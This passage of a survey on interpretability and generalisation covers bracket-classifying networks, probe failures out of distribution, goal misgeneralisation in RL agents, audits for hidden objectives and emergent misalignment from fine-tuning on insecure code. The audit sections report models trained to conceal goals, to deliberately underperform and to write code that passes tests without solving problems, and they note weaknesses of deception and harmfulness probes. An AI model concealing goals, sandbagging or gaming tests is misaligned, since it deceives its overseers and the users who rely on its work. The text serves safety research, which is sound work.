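A third cluster contained 18 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which scored about 55%. They accepted the OOD strings that started with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. The hypothetical rival to Nested described earlier classifies these strings the same way.

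### Leftover circuits

These 18 networks can't be relying on the first bracket alone, because they correctly reject familiar strings such as `(()`. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket check is a vestigial circuit, one that helped early in training and remained after the network learned a better method.

Such a circuit could affect only unfamiliar strings. Suppose a network accepts a string when its total score is positive. A counting part adds 1 when the counts match and subtracts 10 when they don't. A leftover part adds 3 if the first bracket opens and subtracts 3 if it closes.

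| String | Counting part | Leftover part | Total | Verdict | Verdict without the leftover part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` (familiar) | 1 | 3 | 4 | accept | accept |
| `(()` (familiar) | −10 | 3 | −7 | reject | reject |
| `())(` (new) | 1 | 3 | 4 | accept | accept |
| `))((` (new) | 1 | −3 | −2 | reject | accept |

The leftover part never changes the network's answer on familiar strings but determines it on new ones, so ablating it and testing only on familiar strings would wrongly suggest that it does nothing.

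The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Many one-layer networks that ended with Equal-count had earlier scored the same 55%, and every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended with Equal-count. This fits the idea that weight decay removes circuits that no longer help. But the team checked individual verdicts at only five saved points in training, and the circuit itself is still a hypothesis.

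### A head that reveals the rule

The network classifies the string at the end token, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that token to each bracket. They call a bracket a violation if the running balance is negative at that point. A head tracks violations on a string if, for some threshold $t$, every violation gets attention of at least $t$ and every other bracket gets less, or vice versa. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

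Nearly all of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always favours violations. A sign-matching head favours violations if the last bracket is a violation, and the other brackets if it isn't.

| String | Running balance | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))(` (familiar) | 1, 0, −1, −2, −1 | brackets 3–5 | brackets 3–5 |
| `)(((` (familiar) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | bracket 1 | brackets 2–4 |
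| `())(` (new) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | bracket 3 | brackets 1, 2 and 4 |

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned Nested. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50% on the out-of-distribution test. Only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had the head, so its absence is a weaker predictor of the test result than its presence.

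Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a network learns, so they might predict the rule as well as the network's internals do. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on networks that hadn't been used to fit the predictors. The scores are AUROCs, which here means the probability that a predictor ranks a random Nested network above a random non-Nested one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Hyperparameter settings seen before | New settings |
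|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention patterns | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If we already know how similar networks turned out, a network's hyperparameters are the best predictor of what it will do on unseen inputs. Using them is a simple case of predicting behaviour from how a network was trained, which researchers also try to do for the goals of trained agents. Internals become useful when the combination of depth and weight decay is new.

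The general statistics, such as how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string, don't refer to nesting, but they predicted OOD behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical head did. A network's attention can therefore help predict its behaviour without anyone interpreting it. However, using the statistics requires fitting a model to many networks whose OOD behaviour is already known, whereas the definition of a hierarchical head follows from the rule.

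### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether these heads implement Nested, Li and colleagues forced every head in each network to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the OOD strings fell, as expected, in networks whose heads detected violations on those strings. It rose in networks with sign-matching heads, which means those heads had been suppressing the rule that their presence predicts. Ablating one head at a time, or substituting each head's average attention pattern, gave the same result.

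The suppression result appears when the team classifies heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. The forecast, however, requires classifying them by their behaviour on familiar strings, and a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on new ones. When the team classified heads as the forecast requires, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy, so the heads behind the forecast are not, as a group, suppressors.

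It is unclear why a network would develop a head that opposes its own rule. The team conjectures that sign-matching heads are side effects of learning Nested, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Backup circuits may compensate on familiar inputs but fail on others, so a component that seems unnecessary on the training distribution may matter a great deal outside it.

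### Forming English questions

The second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). In all the training sentences, these were the same word. They differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical rule moves "does".

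The models had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so hyperparameters could not predict how each would generalise. Li and colleagues searched the first three layers for attention heads that, just before the question begins, put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of those generalised hierarchically. Of all the models that generalised hierarchically, 85% had such a head.

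Those percentages make the head look more predictive than it is. They imply that 53 of the 79 models were hierarchical, so guessing "hierarchical" every time would be right 67% of the time. The head does carry information, since the percentages also imply that 8 of the 20 models without it, or 40%, were hierarchical. But it is a modest predictor of what a single model will do, with an AUROC of 0.76.

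It is also unclear what these heads represent, because the main auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so attention to it fits both rules. Ablating the heads changed the average OOD score by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect, so the predictive pattern neither supported nor suppressed the rule here.

### Predicting errors from causal variables

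In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) find that the most reliable predictors are variables with a causal role in the task. This seems to conflict with the conclusion above. In their main experiments, they tried to predict which of Llama 3 8B's answers would be wrong.

One was the name-completion task described earlier, with sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to". The key variable is the answer's position, first name or second. Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

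1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary inputs to find where the model stores the position.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and save the activations at that place. Suppose it answers "Ana", the first name.
3. Copy the saved activations into runs on sentences that the model is known to complete correctly, such as one about Carl and Dina.
4. Check how strongly those runs now favour the first name, Carl. If they do so consistently, predict that the original answer was right. If the results are mixed, predict an error.

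The team compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output, and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. The scores below are AUROCs on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Task and change to the inputs | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
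|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, with names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Checking whether a price lies in a range, with another currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of 10 such shifts. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, and confidence did slightly better on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to their limited knowledge of the mechanism, because questions on law and algebra share little beyond their format. Some early-layer representations predicted errors poorly even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake.

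Huang and colleagues' findings mostly don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a network will follow, using only familiar inputs and a correlation across many networks. Huang and colleagues predict which of a single model's answers are wrong, using its activations and output on the new input itself. Their method can flag a doubtful answer when it appears, but it can't identify in advance which kinds of input will cause errors. Sign-matching heads also have a causal role, since ablating them changes behaviour, though not in the expected direction.

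Huang and colleagues hold that only features the model uses can reliably indicate its behaviour, but the question-forming models contain a signal that ablation suggests they don't use. That signal is too weak to settle the disagreement. A by-product of a rule can be informative when there are many similar networks from which to learn the correlation. For a single model, where this isn't possible, a known causal role gives a better reason to expect a signal to persist.

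### Probes outside their training data

A probe is a trained model, so its training data may not determine what it learns to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this with a task in which a model knows a secret bit and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a probe's training data include only reports to the ally, the truth always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. Probes trained this way tracked that answer, so they scored near zero at detecting the truth when the model faced a rival. That score could be mistaken for a sign that the truth had vanished or reversed inside the model. Probes trained on both situations recovered the truth perfectly at the final layer.

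Detectors of harmful requests can fail in a similar way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 70B, one probe correctly classified 99.4% of held-out requests from the same sets, but recognised only 0.4% of the harmful requests in another collection, AdvBench. It correctly labelled 94.6% of a new set of harmless requests. The probe's cut-off was useless on the new data because it labelled nearly all the new requests harmless, though the probe may still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

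A further test showed that such probes respond largely to how a request is worded. The team replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63–92% of these harmless versions as harmful, but when the team reworded them, 83–100% of the labels were correct. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases had also scored 84–100% on familiar data, so the probes' high scores there were poor evidence that they detected harm. Three of the models could evidently make the distinction that the probes missed, since asking them whether a request was harmful gave at least 96.5% accuracy on every dataset tested.

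When a probe fails on new data, researchers can train a second one on those data, as in the earlier example of English and French. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, and the new probes worked well, so the information was still there. But when Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained probes for whether a statement is true on statements with typos, changed word order or translation, true and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar. The models' own true-or-false judgements also got worse. The effect ranged from almost nothing in Gemma 3 4B to a steep decline in Llama 3.1 70B. Negation did not harm retrained probes, so earlier failures on negated statements probably came from the probes rather than the models.

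Training probes on more varied data can help if the network's internals still contain the relevant information. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on text in several styles, and they reached average AUROCs of 0.979–0.983 on styles not included in training. Some detectors transfer reasonably well without such varied data. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a factual-error detector given only the question mostly kept an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88 on new datasets.

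A universal detector may still be unrealistic. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues improved on a baseline by 0.032 with a single deception probe, and by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit than to the improvement a monitor would achieve on an unknown type of deception. Probes also have to label inputs that fit none of their categories. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained to label statements as true or false often confidently classified statements that were neither.

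### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers hoped that SAE features would transfer better, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features is less likely to rely on accidental patterns. In a 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On new jailbreaks, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and SAE probes did no better. Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, failed on the same general problem. The two teams used different data and different shifts between training and test inputs, so a claim about whether harmfulness probes generalise needs to specify both.

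Accidental patterns may not be the main reason SAE probes do worse on shifted data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers had a language model rank the features in each probe by how spurious they seemed, then removed the worst. This recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Evidently, features that seem relevant can also behave differently on new data.

Choosing the right feature is also difficult. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the text provided. A few transferred well to some new datasets, in one case as well as a linear probe, but the usual method of picking the features that perform best on familiar data could miss them.

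Superposition adds a problem that better selection can't solve. In the earlier example of five features stored in a plane, features 1 and 3 together gave a strong false reading for feature 2. A probe that detects feature 2 perfectly when features appear one at a time could therefore wrongly report it when 1 and 3 appear together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that both linear probes and SAEs fail on such new combinations of known features. In its toy example, the training data paired feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, and the test paired 1 with 3. Even an SAE trained on the true feature values failed. Sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input for the few features that best explain it, recovered all the features.

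## How can one tell what goal a trained agent has learned?

Unlike a bracket network, which gives one answer per string, an agent takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. People often predict such behaviour from a goal. Someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can expect it to defend a threatened queen, even in a position that has never come up before.

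Most of the agents discussed here are trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Developers define a reward, a number that depends on what the agent does, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a network that turns what the agent observes into probabilities for its next action. After training, the policy runs without any reward, so knowing the reward isn't enough to tell which goal, if any, the policy has learned.

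### Two senses of "goal"

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic ways of looking for goals, each with its own sense of "goal".

- In the behavioural sense, an agent's goal is the objective that best predicts its choices. The evidence has to come from situations in which rival objectives favour different actions.
- In the mechanistic sense, a goal is an internal representation that drives the choices. Finding the representation isn't enough. An experimenter also has to change it and see the agent head competently for something else.

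A thermostat has a goal in both senses. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts when the heating comes on, and turning the dial makes the thermostat maintain a different temperature. A river has a goal only in the predictive sense, because "reach the sea" predicts its course fairly well but nothing in the water represents the sea.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

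This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal on new inputs. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the data did not favour either goal.

An agent can collect many coins without having learned to seek them, because coins often lie on its path to the right. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

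Training on a few levels that separate the two goals helps agents learn the intended one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level generalised to coins placed anywhere.

"Go right" was only one of several goals that the agents might have learned. They could also have been heading for the wall that stood next to the coin in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, but the agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

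The system also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

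Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether behaviour counts as goal-directed. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent saw and did. One can explain it by a goal or by a "device", a fixed policy that needs no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible rewards $R$ and the second over possible devices $d$, with $\eta$ giving their prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation means low reward and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for an agent that walked reliably to where its target used to be, and 7% for an agent that got stuck after starting from a new square. The sums become intractable in realistic environments, and nobody knows how to choose a sensible prior over all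 possible goals.

### Predicting preferences from training history

CoinRun tests an agent's preference between two goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences among many more goals and tried to predict those preferences from the agents' training alone. Their agents walk through small mazes to an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 agents with a second object in view that gave no reward.

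They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. With four colours and six shapes, some of them new to the agents, there are 24 objects and 276 pairs. Nothing in the training required consistent choices between them. To test for consistency, Brown and Young assumed that each agent gives every object $A$ a score $V_A$ and chooses by the Boltzmann formula,

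$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are. With a score difference of 1 and a temperature of 1, the agent chooses $A$ in $1/(1+0.37)$, or about 73%, of cases. At a temperature of 2 this falls to 62%.

The formula rules out many patterns of choice. If an agent picks $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time, the scores of $A$ and $C$ must differ by 2, so the agent must pick $A$ over $C$ 88% of the time. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the object with the higher score was the one chosen more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

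Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. Agents also kept some preferences from earlier training. One trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds.

The method that predicts these scores, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables and simulates how training would change them:

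1. Each colour and shape gets a value, and an object's score is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value.
2. For the first training stage, the simulation raises the values so as to make reaching the goal more likely. A term that rewards randomness stops the goal's score from rising beyond $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of that term.
3. The next stage starts from the values that the last one left behind.

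If a stage runs to completion and no other object is in view, the list of feature values $u$ changes to

$$u' = u + \frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot u}{\phi\cdot K\phi}\,K\phi,$$

where $\phi$ marks the goal's colour and shape. The numerator is the gap between the goal's present score and its final one. The matrix $K$ divides the increase among the features, giving more to those that the network learns easily, and it can also pass some on to features that the network confuses with them.

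Suppose shapes gain value twice as fast as colours, features are never confused, all values start at zero and the final score is 3.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 2 | 1.33 |

In the last row, a red cross already scores 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 2 points remain, and a third of those go to red. The agent therefore values crosses less than if it had trained on red crosses alone. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would choose the diamond 66% of the time, although its latest training was on crosses. Brown and Young found this pattern in the real agents, where a feature shared by both goals gained value and limited how much the new feature gained. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal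 that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Brown and Young measured the fit by comparing predicted and observed choices, using a loss that is zero for perfect predictions. All 298 agents share one set of 57 fitted numbers. For the second column of results, they fitted the method only to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two.

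| Prediction | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Latent policy gradients, last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Latent policy gradients, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Best possible if features simply add up | 0.125 | – |
| Best possible with 24 free scores per agent | 0.092 | – |

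The last two rows use each agent's observed choices, so a forecast from training can't be expected to match them. Latent policy gradients close 89% of the gap between guessing and the best additive scores. They are weakest at accounting for the order of the two stages. A version that treats the stages as simultaneous does almost as well in the first column, even though order changed the real agents' preferences when the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young suspect that order accounts for little of the overall variation and that their model doesn't yet capture its effect well.

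They also used one kind of network, one training algorithm, one random seed per agent, and objects whose features combine neatly. Goals such as "finish the report without annoying anyone" may not split into parts that add up. They have not extended the method to language models, though that is the aim of a wider research agenda.

### Goal locations inside a maze agent

The scores describe goals in the behavioural sense, whereas Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal in the mechanistic sense in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

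In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. This agent's behaviour is not described well by "get the cheese" or "go to the corner" alone.

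About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. The team inspected the channels and found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. They then intervened in several ways.

- **Swapping the channels between mazes.** When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place, it changed in 40%. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, though not exclusively.
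- **Setting one number.** Raising a single activation out of 32,768 to 5.5 often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.
- **Setting a number in all 11 channels.** This redirected the agent only slightly better than editing one channel. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking circuits that the team didn't find.
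- **Adding or subtracting a "cheese vector"**, the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

The second result is the strongest evidence for a goal in the mechanistic sense, because the agent still found its way through the maze and only its destination changed. But the channels represent where the cheese is, and an agent trained to avoid cheese would need that information too. The location is a goal because later layers steer towards it, and these experiments don't isolate the part of the network that does the steering. Subtracting the cheese vector doesn't isolate it either. According to Mini and colleagues, the subtraction often makes the network act as if it hadn't perceived the cheese, which is different from perceiving the cheese and no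 longer pursuing it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An agent can represent how it will reach a goal as well as the goal itself. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well without a built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. They asked whether it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and acts on them.

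For the first condition, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's activations at a square did far better than probes on the visible board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The evidence for the second condition comes mostly from examples. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious but impossible route and then changed to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate.

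For the third condition, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

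| Layer edited | Agent's own route changed | Same, untrained probe | Box's route changed | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently acts on these representations. Most of the comparison figures varied widely between probes, so the lower success rates for boxes in the first layer are less convincing than the rest. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when its plans became readable, which suggests that the two are connected.

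*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains the algorithm in the weights of a network trained to play Sokoban. Certain channels store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The weights between these channels extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. These values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

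The interventions changed how the agent pursued its goal but not the goal itself, since it still put every box on a target. A similar test of the goal would edit the agent's internal representation of where the targets are and check whether it plans routes to the new locations. Such an edit could plausibly work because the agent searches backward from the targets.

### Searching for hidden objectives in language models

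In a maze, an experimenter can list the likely goals in advance. Language models could have far more, and some might conceal theirs. To test whether investigators could detect a hidden goal, researchers can deliberately train one into a model. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are rewarded and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams who didn't know the objective found it. It also describes an exercise in which investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

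Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The behaviour was taught in one of two ways, and the model was then trained not to confess it in one of two ways. The investigator could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

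The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when one of these tools had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and to 53.2% when another had it write the user's next message. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than these. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

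The internal tools sometimes found useful clues. One model argued against AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 using features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to regulation and criticism of government. With each of two prompt-writing tools, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model's hidden behaviour was to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles.

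The low scores of internal tools therefore depend partly on what the tools reveal and partly on how well this investigator used that information. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may narrow the gap. How a model was trained mattered at least as much. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had read documents describing the behaviour and received the milder training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. For the latter models, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

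An audit of this kind tests for goals in the behavioural sense, since the investigator succeeds by describing what the model does. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as steering users towards emotional attachment, resemble goals, while others, such as becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, are closer to mannerisms. Real audits would also differ because nobody would know whether there was anything to find. An explicit behaviour instilled by narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a goal that emerges gradually throughout training.

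### Goals or conditional habits?

A sceptic can redescribe every agent in this section without mentioning goals. The CoinRun agent has a habit of moving right and jumping over things. The maze agent moves up and to the right unless cheese is nearby. On this view, talk of goals adds nothing useful and may lead us to expect too much, for example that the agent would go to unusual lengths to get the cheese.

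The sceptic can also point out that any behaviour maximises some reward, because one can define a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that examining a network's internals doesn't remove this difficulty. It criticises a mechanistic method that trains a classifier to distinguish the activations of networks trained with sparse feedback from those of networks trained with dense feedback. The method assumes that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness, which the classifier can't test. Behavioural and mechanistic approaches also both presuppose that researchers can list the possible goals in advance. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

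The best reply is to test whether a proposed goal predicts behaviour in new situations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes true goals, which predict behaviour well across changes of distribution, from spurious ones, which predict it well only on a particular distribution. The made-up reward for "whatever the agent does" fails this test because it predicts nothing until the agent has acted. "Get the coin" also fails, because it fitted the agent's behaviour on every training level but not on new ones. "Go right" still predicted the behaviour in the tests with the moved coin and the permeable wall.

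By this standard, the sceptic is partly right. For the maze agent, "get the cheese" predicts 71.4% of outcomes, and a rule that includes distances predicts 82.4%, so the conditional description is better. Mini and colleagues call it a set of context-dependent goals, but "conditional habits" would fit their statistics just as well. The agent's behaviour after they changed one activation is harder to describe as a habit. It found its way through different mazes to places where there was no cheese, which requires something more flexible than a fixed response to each situation.

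For Brown and Young's agents, 24 scores replace 276 separate habits and still predict choices that weren't used to fit them. We can infer little from the scores about how far an agent would go to reach its favourite object, because the experiments never varied how hard the objects were to reach. One could test this by putting the preferred object at the end of a much longer path, or by blocking the usual path to see whether the agent takes a detour. An agent with a goal should give up only when the detour's extra length outweighs the difference in score, whereas a habit tied to the usual path should fail as soon as that path is blocked.

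Conclusions about an agent's goal depend on which variables the experimenter measures. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that its measure would reveal little if applied to a language model's text alone, and that finding no evidence of a goal with respect to some variables doesn't show that the system has none. For a model that edits software, the relevant variables might be whether the tests pass, whether the program works and whether the user is satisfied. Checking whether the tests pass wouldn't distinguish an honest model from one that writes the expected answers into the code, but checking whether the program works would.

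## Why can narrow fine-tuning change behaviour across unrelated tasks?

Fine-tuning can change a language model far more broadly than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about subjects other than programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

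The result is a useful test for theories of generalisation because the training data don't determine it. A model that writes vulnerable code only when asked for code would fit the examples as well as one that acts maliciously everywhere. Fine-tuning on secure code doesn't have the same effect, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause. In another control, which Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the spread to other topics seems to depend on what the code implies about its author.

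### Fine-tuning as evidence about an author

One way to explain this control is to treat each training example as evidence about its author. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that an author is careful rather than malicious. Suppose also that malicious authors put an unrequested vulnerability in 50% of their programs, and careful authors do so by accident in 5%. Each vulnerable program then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three programs make the odds even and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If a teacher has asked for a vulnerable example, both kinds of author will supply one, so the odds don't change.

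Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but a model that predicts text partly by representing its author might change in a similar way. A change in the represented author would affect answers on every topic. Nadaf calls this the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which fine-tuning strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour.

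### Persona features

If fine-tuning changes the represented author, the change should be visible inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They also produced misaligned models by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Their method had four steps:

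1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and record the average activation of each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activation rose most.
3. Steer with each feature, adding it to the original model and subtracting it from the misaligned ones, to find the features that control misalignment.
4. Interpret those features by reading the texts that activate them most.

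The strongest feature, which the team named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. But "an evil persona" is a simplification of what changed, because no single feature reproduced the whole pattern of behaviour of any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and several of the other nine features the team studied responded to sarcasm or satire.

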